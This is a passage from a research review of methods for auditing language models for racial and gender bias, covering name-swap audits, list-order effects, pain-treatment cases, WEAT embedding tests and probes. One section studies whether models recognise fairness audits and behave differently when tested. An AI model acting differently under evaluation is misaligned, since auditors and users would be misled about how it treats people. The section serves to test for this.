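The yes-or-no hiring decisions had an even lower limit, about half a percentage point. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the difference between Black and White applicants was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The interval is this narrow partly because each model ran at temperature 0 on only 12 hiring profiles. If a model clearly accepts seven of them and clearly rejects the other five, no name will change its decisions, however many the auditor tries. A larger set of profiles would probably include more borderline ones.

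Although none of the results were significant, the models probably do favor Black applicants slightly and fairly consistently in ratings. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. The lending difference is about three standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.002. That would easily be significant in a single test, but with 36 tests the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014.

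One of the study's checks almost produced a false finding. When the researchers reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But the program that assigned names for this check had given Black names to weaker applications. Those applications had an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the ones given White names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points. An error in assigning names can therefore look like a much larger bias than any the audit found.

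Vohra and Ravikiran also repeated Lukk's test with the original aid appeals. They found differences in the same directions, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may depend on something in those appeals. It may also depend on Lukk's ranking method, which required the models to order the claimants without ties.

### Forced choices and list order

When two candidates are practically equal, a model that has to choose one often does so by the order in which they appear. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, showed five small open models sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025" and asked which of two first names fitted better. Across 300,000 answers, the odds of choosing the name listed first ranged from 2.5 to 1 in one model to 22 to 1 in another. The models also tended to prefer women's names, names popular in the 1980s and names typical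 of White people, but list order had a larger effect than any of these, and race had the smallest effect.

Randomizing the order, as Bhetwal and colleagues did, keeps an effect of list order from being mistaken for a preference for a group, but a strong order effect can still hide a real preference. Suppose a model's preference for one of two names multiplies the odds of choosing it by 1.5. If order has no effect, the model chooses that name 60% of the time. If order alone would give the first name odds of 22 to 1, the model chooses the preferred name 97% of the time when it comes first and 6% when it comes second. The average is 52%, close to the 50% expected with no preference.

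List order also affected Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, which used larger models and allowed ties. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or sex was about half that, at 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects was well within the margin of error.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show how much a forced choice can exaggerate a small preference. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, with no names and with English as the only language. To each they added a section on community activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through obvious, moderate or subtle clues. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. Every model was right every time when the clues were obvious, but accuracy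 ranged from 9% to 69% across models when they were subtle. Removing names and languages from résumés therefore doesn't make them anonymous to a model.

The researchers next had the models compare pairs of these résumés. When the models had to choose one, they selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, below the 0.8 benchmark of the four-fifths rule. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

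The ratio is so low partly because, in a head-to-head choice, every win for one candidate is a loss for the other. If every pair has one minority and one Anglo candidate, a ratio of 0.39 means the minority candidate wins about 28% of the time and the Anglo candidate 72%. Even a split of 44% to 56% would fail the four-fifths rule. Chen and Xiao also compared each résumé with a version that lacked the added section. The models chose the version with the section 59% to 63% of the time, depending on the background it suggested. By this measure, the ratio between any two backgrounds is at least 0.93.

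Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious and attribute it to list order and a general preference for résumés with more content. But if each candidate appeared first equally often, order alone couldn't favor one group. A weak preference for one group that only matters in a tie may still have contributed. It would do little harm in a system that scores applicants separately, and they found that any effect common to the minority groups was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. But it could decide who gets the interview when an employer has one slot and two equally good applicants. The audit should therefore allow ties only if the deployed system does.

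### Models that recognize an audit

A model might also behave more fairly because it recognizes that someone is testing it. Consistent with this, Lukk found disparities several times larger when the test was disguised. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this recognition by showing each model, in a new session, a prompt it had received earlier and asking what the prompt was for. Some questions were open, and others were multiple choice, with "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one option.

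| What the model had received | Called it a fairness test, multiple choice | Called it a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|
| One profile under four names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| One profile four times, differing only in a hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
| Four different profiles, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Four different profiles, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

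The models easily recognize an audit that repeats the same profile. For the disguised rankings, the multiple-choice and open questions gave very different results. The multiple-choice figure is unreliable because the models chose "fairness" slightly more often when all the names came from one group and there was no bias to test. Listing that option seems to have suggested the answer. When asked the open question, the models almost never described the disguised rankings as fairness tests, and they never described requests about a single profile that way.

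When the four profiles were identical, the models ranked them all equal every time. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, which suggests that they weren't trying to hide a preference. Equal ranks are also the sensible answer for equal candidates. This kind of test doesn't measure how a model would treat applicants who differ, as real applicants always do.

The models gave these answers later, in a separate session, so the answers don't show that recognition changes a model's decisions. To test whether it does, a study would need to pose the same decision in prompts that the model recognizes at different rates.

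### Pain treatment

In the United States, racial minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients. In 2021, Logé and others published Q-Pain, a set of clinical cases, and found significant differences between groups in the treatment that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended. Young and Matthews tested 17 more recent models on 50 of these cases and six of their own. They ran some models under several settings, for a total of 24 configurations.

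In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that rating every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. This copying could hide bias in how the models judge different patients, so the researchers removed the rating. The final cases describe only the patient's behavior, such as pacing or grimacing, and the medical findings.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant after correction within a single model, and all six favored Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. When names signaled race instead, DeepSeek without reasoning rated Black men's pain higher by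 almost the same amount as when race was stated, but the difference was no longer significant.

The study gives much stronger evidence against differences in pain ratings than against differences in opioid decisions. On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a gap in pain ratings of more than 0.25 points on a 0-to-10 scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. For offering an opioid, they ruled out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in 229 comparisons, but a gap of more than 5 points in only 170. For recommending the high dose, the numbers were 222 and 118. A 5-point gap in who gets an opioid would matter to patients. The first part of the study, which used only the six other cases, couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid decisions.

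The cases also left the models little room to discriminate. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could offer one to other groups only slightly more often. In each of the six other cases, Llama 3.2 gave every patient the same pain rating. A model whose answers barely change within a case will pass a swap test even if it judges pain poorly.

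The choice of model affected recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for 6% of White men, and Llama 3.2 for 93%. A higher-precision copy of Gemma 3, running on a commercial service, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the copy on the researchers' own computer. An audit of one copy may therefore be a poor guide to how another behaves.

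### Higher salary estimates for men

Keita and colleagues found a bias in favor of men, the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) to estimate a salary for each version. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715.

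But the men's and women's versions differed in more than names and pronouns. In one pair, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". The researchers chose this wording because people often describe men and women this way, but an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

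To separate the two causes, they took 300 of the résumés and combined each name with each style of wording. The table shows how much a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimated salary when the wording stayed the same, and how much the masculine wording raised it when the name stayed the same.

| Model | Recruiter: man's name | Recruiter: masculine wording | Expert: man's name | Expert: masculine wording |
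|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | 1.03% | −0.19%* | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45%* | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47%* | 2.85% |

\* Not significant after correction.

The wording mattered in all eight cases, while the name had a significant effect in only four. The wording accounts for the whole gap for GPT-4o-mini, but the other models seem to give men's names a premium of between 1% and 2% in at least some roles.

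Telling the models to ignore everything but the name widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations, although they still received the full résumé. Mentioning fairness training in the expert's description narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others.

Keita and colleagues suggest that their results need not conflict with Karvonen and Marks's, because a salary estimate and an interview decision are different outputs. A model might treat a request to estimate someone's salary as a question about what employers actually pay, and women still earn less than comparable men. An interview decision depends instead on what the employer ought to do. Neither study tested this explanation, but an auditor could by asking the same model for both the likely salary and a fair one.

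The researchers also asked for job recommendations, where ordinary randomness can easily look like bias. GPT-4o-mini's lists of five recommended jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap of only 0.37 (the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles across both lists). But in a separate check on eight résumés, the overlap was 0.52 between two lists for the same prompt and 0.53 between lists for a man and a woman, so changing the applicant's sex made no detectable difference.

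### Equal averages and unstable extremes

Many employers use language models to summarize applications for a person to judge. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write 982,656 summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited the job.

Across eight combinations of race and sex, the average length differed by less than one word, and the average tone by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. A minority of the assessment sentences showed larger differences. For one chief executive candidate, the summary credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name but listed "staff management" as an accomplishment under a Black man's name. A program that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge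 scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

To judge whether names caused such differences, Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice. For each model, they set a threshold that only 5% of the differences between repeated runs exceeded. Changing the name produced differences above this threshold more than 5% of the time in the three open models, but only about 5% of the time in GPT-4o-mini.

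Between 72% and 88% of the applications with an extreme change under a new name also had one when rerun under the same name. Running each application twice under one name is therefore an easy way to find most of the cases that a person should review.

The comparison with repeated runs may also exaggerate the effect of race. At temperature 0, repeated runs differ only through small technical effects, so any edit to the prompt might change the text more than a rerun does. A placebo swap between two names from the same group would be a better control. The researchers found that extreme changes were less common between names of the same race than between names of different races. But their same-race pairs also shared a surname, so those prompts differed by one word instead of two.

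Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score applicants from 1 to 10 using Gemma's summaries. The table shows how often two versions of the same application scored on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the assessment sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés directly, average scores differed by group. When GPT-4o-mini read only the assessment sentences, the averages no longer differed significantly, but individual applicants' results depended more on which version it read. Judged by group averages alone, this would look like an improvement. The names may not explain all of the increased variation, because eight separately written sentences would vary somewhat even if all eight applicants had the same name. Whole summaries,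 which recruiters would normally receive, gave more stable results than résumés with one judge and less stable results with the other.

### Comparing the explanations

The evidence that context has an effect is the most direct, because Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt while keeping the résumés and most of the models the same. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts had no company description and no limit on how many people to accept, so their finding of no significant gaps agrees with Karvonen and Marks's results for plain prompts, despite the apparent conflict between the two studies.

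Statistical power can't explain why one hiring study found average gaps of up to 12 points and the other found none, because Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no test would have detected a gap of half a point. Low power is more of a concern for the opioid decisions. Strict corrections can also hide a small effect that recurs across studies. When the prompt stated the patient's race, Young and Matthews found slightly higher pain ratings for Black patients than for White ones in 15 of 17 configurations, with a median difference of 0.03 points. Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings and Karvonen and Marks's interviews differed in the same direction. The agreement is suggestive, but the results aren't independent because developers train their models on similar data.

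Newer models may well have different biases from older ones. Gao and others (2026), whom Vohra and Ravikiran cite, found that the direction of racial bias in résumé screening reversed between older and newer models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also showed differences between groups on the Q-Pain cases, while recent models showed almost none. But age can't explain why Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points when only the prompt changed.

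Weak cues probably account for some of the null results. Tonneau and colleagues found that models often fail to link a name to a race, and in the pain study, the only differences that survived correction within a model came from explicit labels. But names were enough to produce large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's detailed prompts, so a null result with names in a plain prompt doesn't mean that names never affect the model's output.

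The form of the answer matters most when candidates are nearly equal. The disparity Chen and Xiao found depended on whether the models could declare a tie. Asking for reasoning removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's tests but not in another. Rating and ranking gave similar results in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, so the reversal Lukk reported doesn't seem to be general.

The least certain explanation is that models recognize the test. Karvonen and Marks didn't measure recognition, but it could explain the larger gaps they found with detailed prompts if those prompts looked less like an audit. It is a poor explanation for Vohra and Ravikiran's null results, since their models almost never identified the disguised rankings or single profiles as fairness tests when asked an open question. An auditor could test this explanation by asking models about the purpose of both plain and detailed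 prompts, then checking whether the gap is larger for prompts that fewer models identify as tests.

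## Association tests on embeddings

An *association test* measures whether one set of words lies closer to some attribute words than another set does, for example whether men's names lie closer to words about careers than women's names do. It uses only embeddings, whereas a swap audit compares a model's outputs. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the best-known version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

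The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. People sort much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than with the opposite pairing. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of sorting speed.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a published collection of word embeddings. GloVe gives each word one vector of 300 numbers, based on which other words occur within ten words of it in 840 billion words of web text. Words that tend to occur near the same words get similar vectors.

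### The score and the effect size

The test needs two sets of *target words*, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of *attribute words*, A and B, such as career and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the name lies closer, on average, to the career words. The effect size compares the two sets of names:

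d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

Suppose X contains John and Paul, with scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and Y contains Amy and Lisa, with scores of 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.08 and 0, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0447, so d is 0.08 / 0.0447, or 1.79. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The maximum is 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the paper.

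Dividing every score by 100 gives the names scores of 0.001, 0.0006, 0.0002 and −0.0002, and shrinks the difference between the averages to 0.0008. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so d is still 1.79. A large d therefore shows that the two sets separate cleanly, but the distance between them may be tiny.

Adding 0.5 to each of the original scores doesn't change d either, although all four names would then lie much closer to the career words than to the family words. So a large d shows only that women's names lean further toward family than men's names do, not that they lie closer to family than to careers. Auditors can prevent both misunderstandings by publishing the individual scores.

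### Why four words are too few

A *permutation test* checks whether the result could be due to chance. It reassigns the target words to two sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four names can form two sets of two in six ways, and in the example the real split gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. This is the smallest p-value possible with four words, so no effect on four words can be significant at the 5% level, however large d is.

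With three words in each target set, there are 20 ways to split the pooled words into two equal sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With four words per set, there are 70 splits and the minimum is 0.014. Nine of the ten tests in the 2017 paper have at least eight words per set, which gives 12,870 splits or more.

The paper's text describes counting ties as well, but its formula counts only splits with a strictly greater difference. With the four names, the formula would give a p-value of 0, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The real split should count as one of the possibilities.

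Even a correct p-value describes only variation among words. GloVe pools the writing of everyone in its training text, so the test can't measure how associations vary from person to person, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out.

### The original findings

All ten tests gave significant results in the direction that earlier studies of people had suggested.

| Target words | Attribute words | d |
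|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 |
| White and Black names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 |
| White and Black names from résumés | Pleasant and unpleasant, long lists | 1.50 |
| White and Black names from résumés | Pleasant and unpleasant, short lists | 1.28 |
| Men's and women's names | Career and family | 1.81 |
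| Mathematics and arts | Male and female | 1.06 |
| Science and arts | Male and female | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical disease | Temporary and permanent | 1.38 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21 |

The résumé names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, excluding some that were too rare in the web text. The names that drew more callbacks also lie closer to pleasant words. That fits the theory that employers pick up associations from the language around them, but it can't show that those associations are why they called fewer Black applicants.

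The long list of unpleasant words includes "murder", "jail" and "poverty", so the racial result could partly reflect news about crime and inequality. But the effect is still large with the short list, which has none of these words and uses ones like "awful" and "nasty" instead.

Some of the associations are accurate. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly the occupation's name is associated with female words in the embedding and the percentage of its US workers who were women in 2015. An embedding that places "nurse" near female words reflects the fact that most nurses are women, but an employer still shouldn't use it to rank men who apply for nursing jobs.

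### Sentences, words in context and images

GloVe has only one vector for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or loans. Newer language models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so there is no single vector to test. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, list several adaptations:

- SEAT, by May and others (2019), compares embeddings of sentences.
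- CEAT, by Guo and Caliskan (2021), treats the effect as varying with the context in which the words appear, and so estimates a range of effects.
- iEAT, by Steed and Caliskan (2021), compares embeddings of images.

Other researchers have extended the test to speech and generated video. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) replaces cosine similarities with the probabilities a model assigns to words in short sentences about what someone likes.

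### Generating tests automatically

All these tests check for a bias that somebody already suspects. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) instead presents a program that generates its own tests from a list of first names and an embedding.

1. *Group the names.* The program removes names with other common meanings, such as "May" and "Virginia", and sorts the rest into 12 clusters of similar vectors. It receives no information about race, sex or age.
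2. *Group the words.* It sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 clusters, which turn out to cover topics such as food, sports and occupations.
3. *Match words to names.* Within each topic, it gives each word to the nearest group of names, then picks the three words that most distinguish each group from the others.
4. *Check for chance.* It rotates all the word vectors together in a random direction, leaves the names where they are, and picks the best words again. It does this 10,000 times and counts how often the random match is at least as strong as the real one.

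A rotation keeps the distances among the words but destroys any relationship between words and names. The program must choose the words again after each rotation, because the best three words out of hundreds will look close to any group of names. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because it tests hundreds of associations at once.

The clusters largely corresponded to social groups. In word2vec, an embedding trained on Google News, one cluster contained names held mostly by Hispanic people. Another was evidently Israeli, a group that an American auditor might not have thought to test. Among words about crime, the program matched "aggravated robbery" to a cluster that includes Dashaun and Demetrius, and "tax evasion" to one that includes Lucien and Antonia.

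A significant match shows that names and words are related in the training text, but the relation need not be a stereotype. Swinger and colleagues therefore showed the words to US crowd workers and asked which group of names society would stereotypically link to them. The workers chose from about eight groups on average. The table's figures, except the count of significant matches, cover the 12 strongest tests for each embedding.

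| Embedding | Significant matches | Workers' top choice agreed | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

Guessing would produce agreement roughly one time in eight, so many of the matches reflect familiar stereotypes. But only the 37% of workers who could place most of a sample of names in the right cluster took part, and they earned a bonus for agreeing with each other.

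Removing names from the data wouldn't remove these associations. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, and the reverse is true of "cab driver". Changing the sport on a résumé with no name could therefore change which job the résumé appears to suit.

The method can find only groups whose names form a cluster. First names produced no substantial Asian American cluster, but surnames did. The method is likely to miss members of small groups with ordinary names.

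### Word choice and frequency

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how easily the choice of words can determine the result. When they compared "door" with "curtain", "door" was more male with "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words, but more female with "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2, the maximum, in both cases.

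With one word in each set, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two scores, so d is always either 2 or −2. Ethayarajh and colleagues call both results highly significant, but their p-values of 0 fit the formula that doesn't count the actual split. Two words can be split only two ways, so if the actual split is counted, the p-value can't be below 0.5. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust tests with few words.

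Longer lists make such reversals less likely. Taking the lists from published psychology experiments, as Caliskan and colleagues did, keeps auditors from choosing words that give the answer they want. But *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) finds that studies usually use short lists and often include no neutral words for comparison.

Word frequency can also distort the score, because common words tend to have longer vectors in embeddings such as word2vec, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose "joy" is more common than "agony", and their vectors have lengths of 5 and 4. A target word whose vector has length 1 occurs equally readily with both, so its dot product with each is the same, say 2. Its cosine similarity is 2/5 = 0.40 with "joy" and 2/4 = 0.50 with "agony", so it appears to lean toward "agony", with a score of 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10.

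The lean generally doesn't cancel completely when the test compares the two sets, because target words lean by different amounts. A second word with dot products of 1 would score −0.05, and the test would show a difference between two words that are both neutral. The words in pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, so the problem matters more for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The proof also assumes that the embedding perfectly reproduces the word statistics of its training text, but real embeddings only approximate them.

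Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't divide by the lengths of the attribute words:

association of w = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

Here x and y are a pair of words such as "man" and "woman". Comparing this number with the value it would have if the embedding matched its training text exactly shows how much the embedding adds. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, 200 neutral words had an average gender association of 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. The female association of "nurse" was more than five times as strong in the embedding as in the text.

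They attribute the increase to indirect similarity. Two words can be close together because they occur with the same other words, even if they seldom occur together. Training text is still the source of much of the association, and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) develops a way to trace that association to particular documents.

### Embeddings in a narrow cone

In many language models, almost all embedding vectors point in nearly the same direction. Ono and colleagues measured this by comparing 2,000 randomly chosen vectors from each of seven models. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.997. Unrelated words look almost identical by this measure, and a few directions with high variance can obscure differences in meaning.

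Their remedy is *whitening*, which moves the center of the vectors to zero and then rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. For example, in the set (14, 1), (14, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1), the first two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), turns them into (4, 1) and (4, −1), with a similarity of 0.88. The first entry still varies four times as much as the second, so whitening shrinks it by a factor of four relative to the second. The two vectors then point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their similarity is 0.

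A narrow cone distorts d when it affects some words more than others. If it shrank all differences between cosines by the same factor, d would stay the same, as it did when every score was 100 times smaller.

Ono and colleagues ran the ten original tests on all seven models, a total of 70 combinations, before and after whitening. For models whose word vectors depend on context, they averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences.

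| Model | Average similarity before whitening | Tests that gained or lost significance, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 |
| GloVe (a smaller version) | 0.192 | 1 |
| BERT, retrained to spread its vectors | 0.386 | 4 |
| RoBERTa, retrained in the same way | 0.475 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 |

Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it, a total of 31%. Some of these may already have been close to the threshold, but effect sizes changed too. In all, 29 results changed significance or had their effect size move by more than 0.5. An auditor therefore can't treat the original scores as an upper or a lower limit.

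The strongest evidence that whitening helps comes from tests with an uncontroversial answer. Before whitening, weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were in GPT-2's embeddings (d = −0.87). After whitening, the instruments were closer (d = 1.05). Whitening also raised the correlation between GPT-2's word similarities and people's judgments of which words are related from 0.263 to 0.620.

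The race tests, which account for eight of the 12 lost results, are harder to interpret. In GloVe, the effect for one set of White and Black names fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The original result could have been an artifact. But whitening shrinks the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so it would hide a real association if one of those directions carried real information about race. Unlike for weapons, there is no agreed answer to check the results against.

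The table gives another reason for caution, because RoBERTa has one of the narrowest cones but only one changed result, while word2vec has hardly any cone and three changed results. Whitening must be doing more than correcting for the cone. Ono and colleagues also didn't test how much their results depend on the Wikipedia text they used to calculate the mean and covariance. They recommend publishing scores from before and after whitening, which is sensible as long as it's unclear which scores are more accurate.

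### Whether the scores predict behavior

Even an accurate association score is of limited use to an auditor if it doesn't predict what a system does. Goldfarb-Tarrant and others (2021) compared bias scores for embeddings with bias in applications and found that the two often diverged. This may be because an application uses only part of what an embedding contains, or because further training changes which parts matter. A low score also doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a classifier trained on the embeddings might still recover it. Later evidence is mixed. Ghate and others (2025) found a correlation between embedding bias and application bias in models that combine images and text.

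In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) made a new attempt to measure associations in models that generate text. Their Relative Probability Association Metric uses the model's next-word probabilities instead of cosines. They give the model the prompt "These words are associated: man and", read off the probability of each attribute word, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the list contained only "math" and "art", with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.006, the rescaled values would be 0.25 and 0.75.

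Rescaling removes differences in how likely the model is to continue with any word on the list. For one of the two prompts, the correlation between GPT-2's scores for the pleasantness of words and human ratings was 0.85 with rescaling and 0.02 without it.

RPAM reproduced all ten of the original associations in GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral 7B. However, none of the ten tests uses words that should show no association, so a measure that always gave a positive result would do equally well.

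To test whether RPAM predicts behavior, Hodel and colleagues compared its scores with the same models' answers. They asked one model to rate the pleasantness of words and two others to classify phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. The table also shows how well human ratings matched the models' answers. The film review numbers are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would score 0.5.

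| Task | Match between RPAM and the model's answers | Match between human ratings and the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct rates words | 0.73 (correlation) | 0.89 (correlation) |
| Mistral classifies reviews | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2, trained for this task, classifies reviews | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These strong relationships show that a score taken from inside a model can predict its answers. But human ratings predicted the answers at least as well in every task, without access to the model. The researchers also chose their prompts partly by how well they matched human ratings of words when tested in GPT-2, using some of the same data.

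More importantly, none of the tasks involved a decision about a person. Nobody has shown that RPAM can predict, for example, that a model will refuse a loan to someone called Lakisha. That requires a much larger inference than predicting that a model will call "love" pleasant because it associates "love" with pleasant words.

### Different models for embeddings and decisions

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, reports both an association test and a test of models' decisions about job candidates. The researchers wrote 40 job advertisements, half with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six chat models, acting as recruiters, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman with the same qualifications.

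| Candidate | Competitive wording | Collaborative wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 (not significant) |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi then ran WEAT on the advertisements, using embeddings from Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The competitive advertisements were closer to male words, relative to female words, than the collaborative ones were, with d between 1.01 and 1.45. The researchers present this as support for the ratings, but they call it indirect because neither embedding model made any of the recommendations. Both models would probably associate competitive language with men whether or not the six chat models treated women unfairly.

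The study's other results suggest that the association scores are a poor guide to the ratings. Job titles alone gave effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45, at the top of the range, but when the chat models received only the titles, the wording had no significant effect on ratings for either sex. When they received only the descriptions, the gap for women was 0.69 points. When the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in the same advertisements, the ratings they gave as women hardly differed between the two kinds of advertisement (8.35 and 8.47).

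Kitahara and Yamaguchi also conclude that the collaborative advertisements lie closer to female words than to male ones. That doesn't follow from d, which could be the same if both kinds of advertisement lay closer to the male words and the competitive ones were closer still.

A fairer test would take both measurements from the same model. All six chat models have downloadable weights, so an auditor could compute each advertisement's association score from a chat model's own embeddings and compare it with the gap between that model's ratings for men and women. With 40 advertisements and six models, this would show whether the advertisements with the most male associations are also the ones each model recommends least to women.

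## Testing what group information a representation contains

An association test covers only the words an auditor chose, so it can miss other group information. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a group from a model's representations, can detect a much wider range of patterns.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's representations of résumés reveal the applicant's sex.

1. *Collect representations.* The auditor runs 2,000 résumés through the model and saves the vector it computes for each. The model itself doesn't change.
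2. *Label them.* The auditor records each applicant's sex, ideally as the applicants reported it.
3. *Split them.* The auditor sets aside 500 vectors for testing. All résumés from one person must go in the same part, or the probe could recognize the person and recall the label.
4. *Train the probe* on the other 1,500 vectors.
5. *Test it* on the 500 and compare the result with chance.

Accuracy can mislead in the last step. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, 78% of the scans come from White patients, so a probe that always predicts "White" is right 78% of the time. Auditors therefore often use the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. For example, if a probe scores how likely each person is to be a woman, it might give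 two women 0.9 and 0.4 and two men 0.6 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in three of the four woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1. Ties count as half, so the probe that always predicts "White" gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A *linear* probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and predicts one group if the total is above a threshold. It can miss group information, as in the earlier example where housing and pay schedule reveal a person's group only in combination. If renting and weekly pay are coded as 1, and owning and monthly pay as −1, the vectors in group A are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those in group B are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every weighted sum has an average of 0 in both groups, so no threshold separates them. But the product of the two entries is always 1 in group A and −1 in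 group B. A *non-linear* probe, usually a small neural network, can learn a rule like this.

Linear probes often do as well as small neural networks. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, compared the two on eight text datasets and 11 families of language model. Linear probes were very slightly better on average, but the networks did better on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with 10 to 20 times as many training examples as two similar datasets. A network has more weights to fit, so it may need a lot of data to outperform a linear probe.

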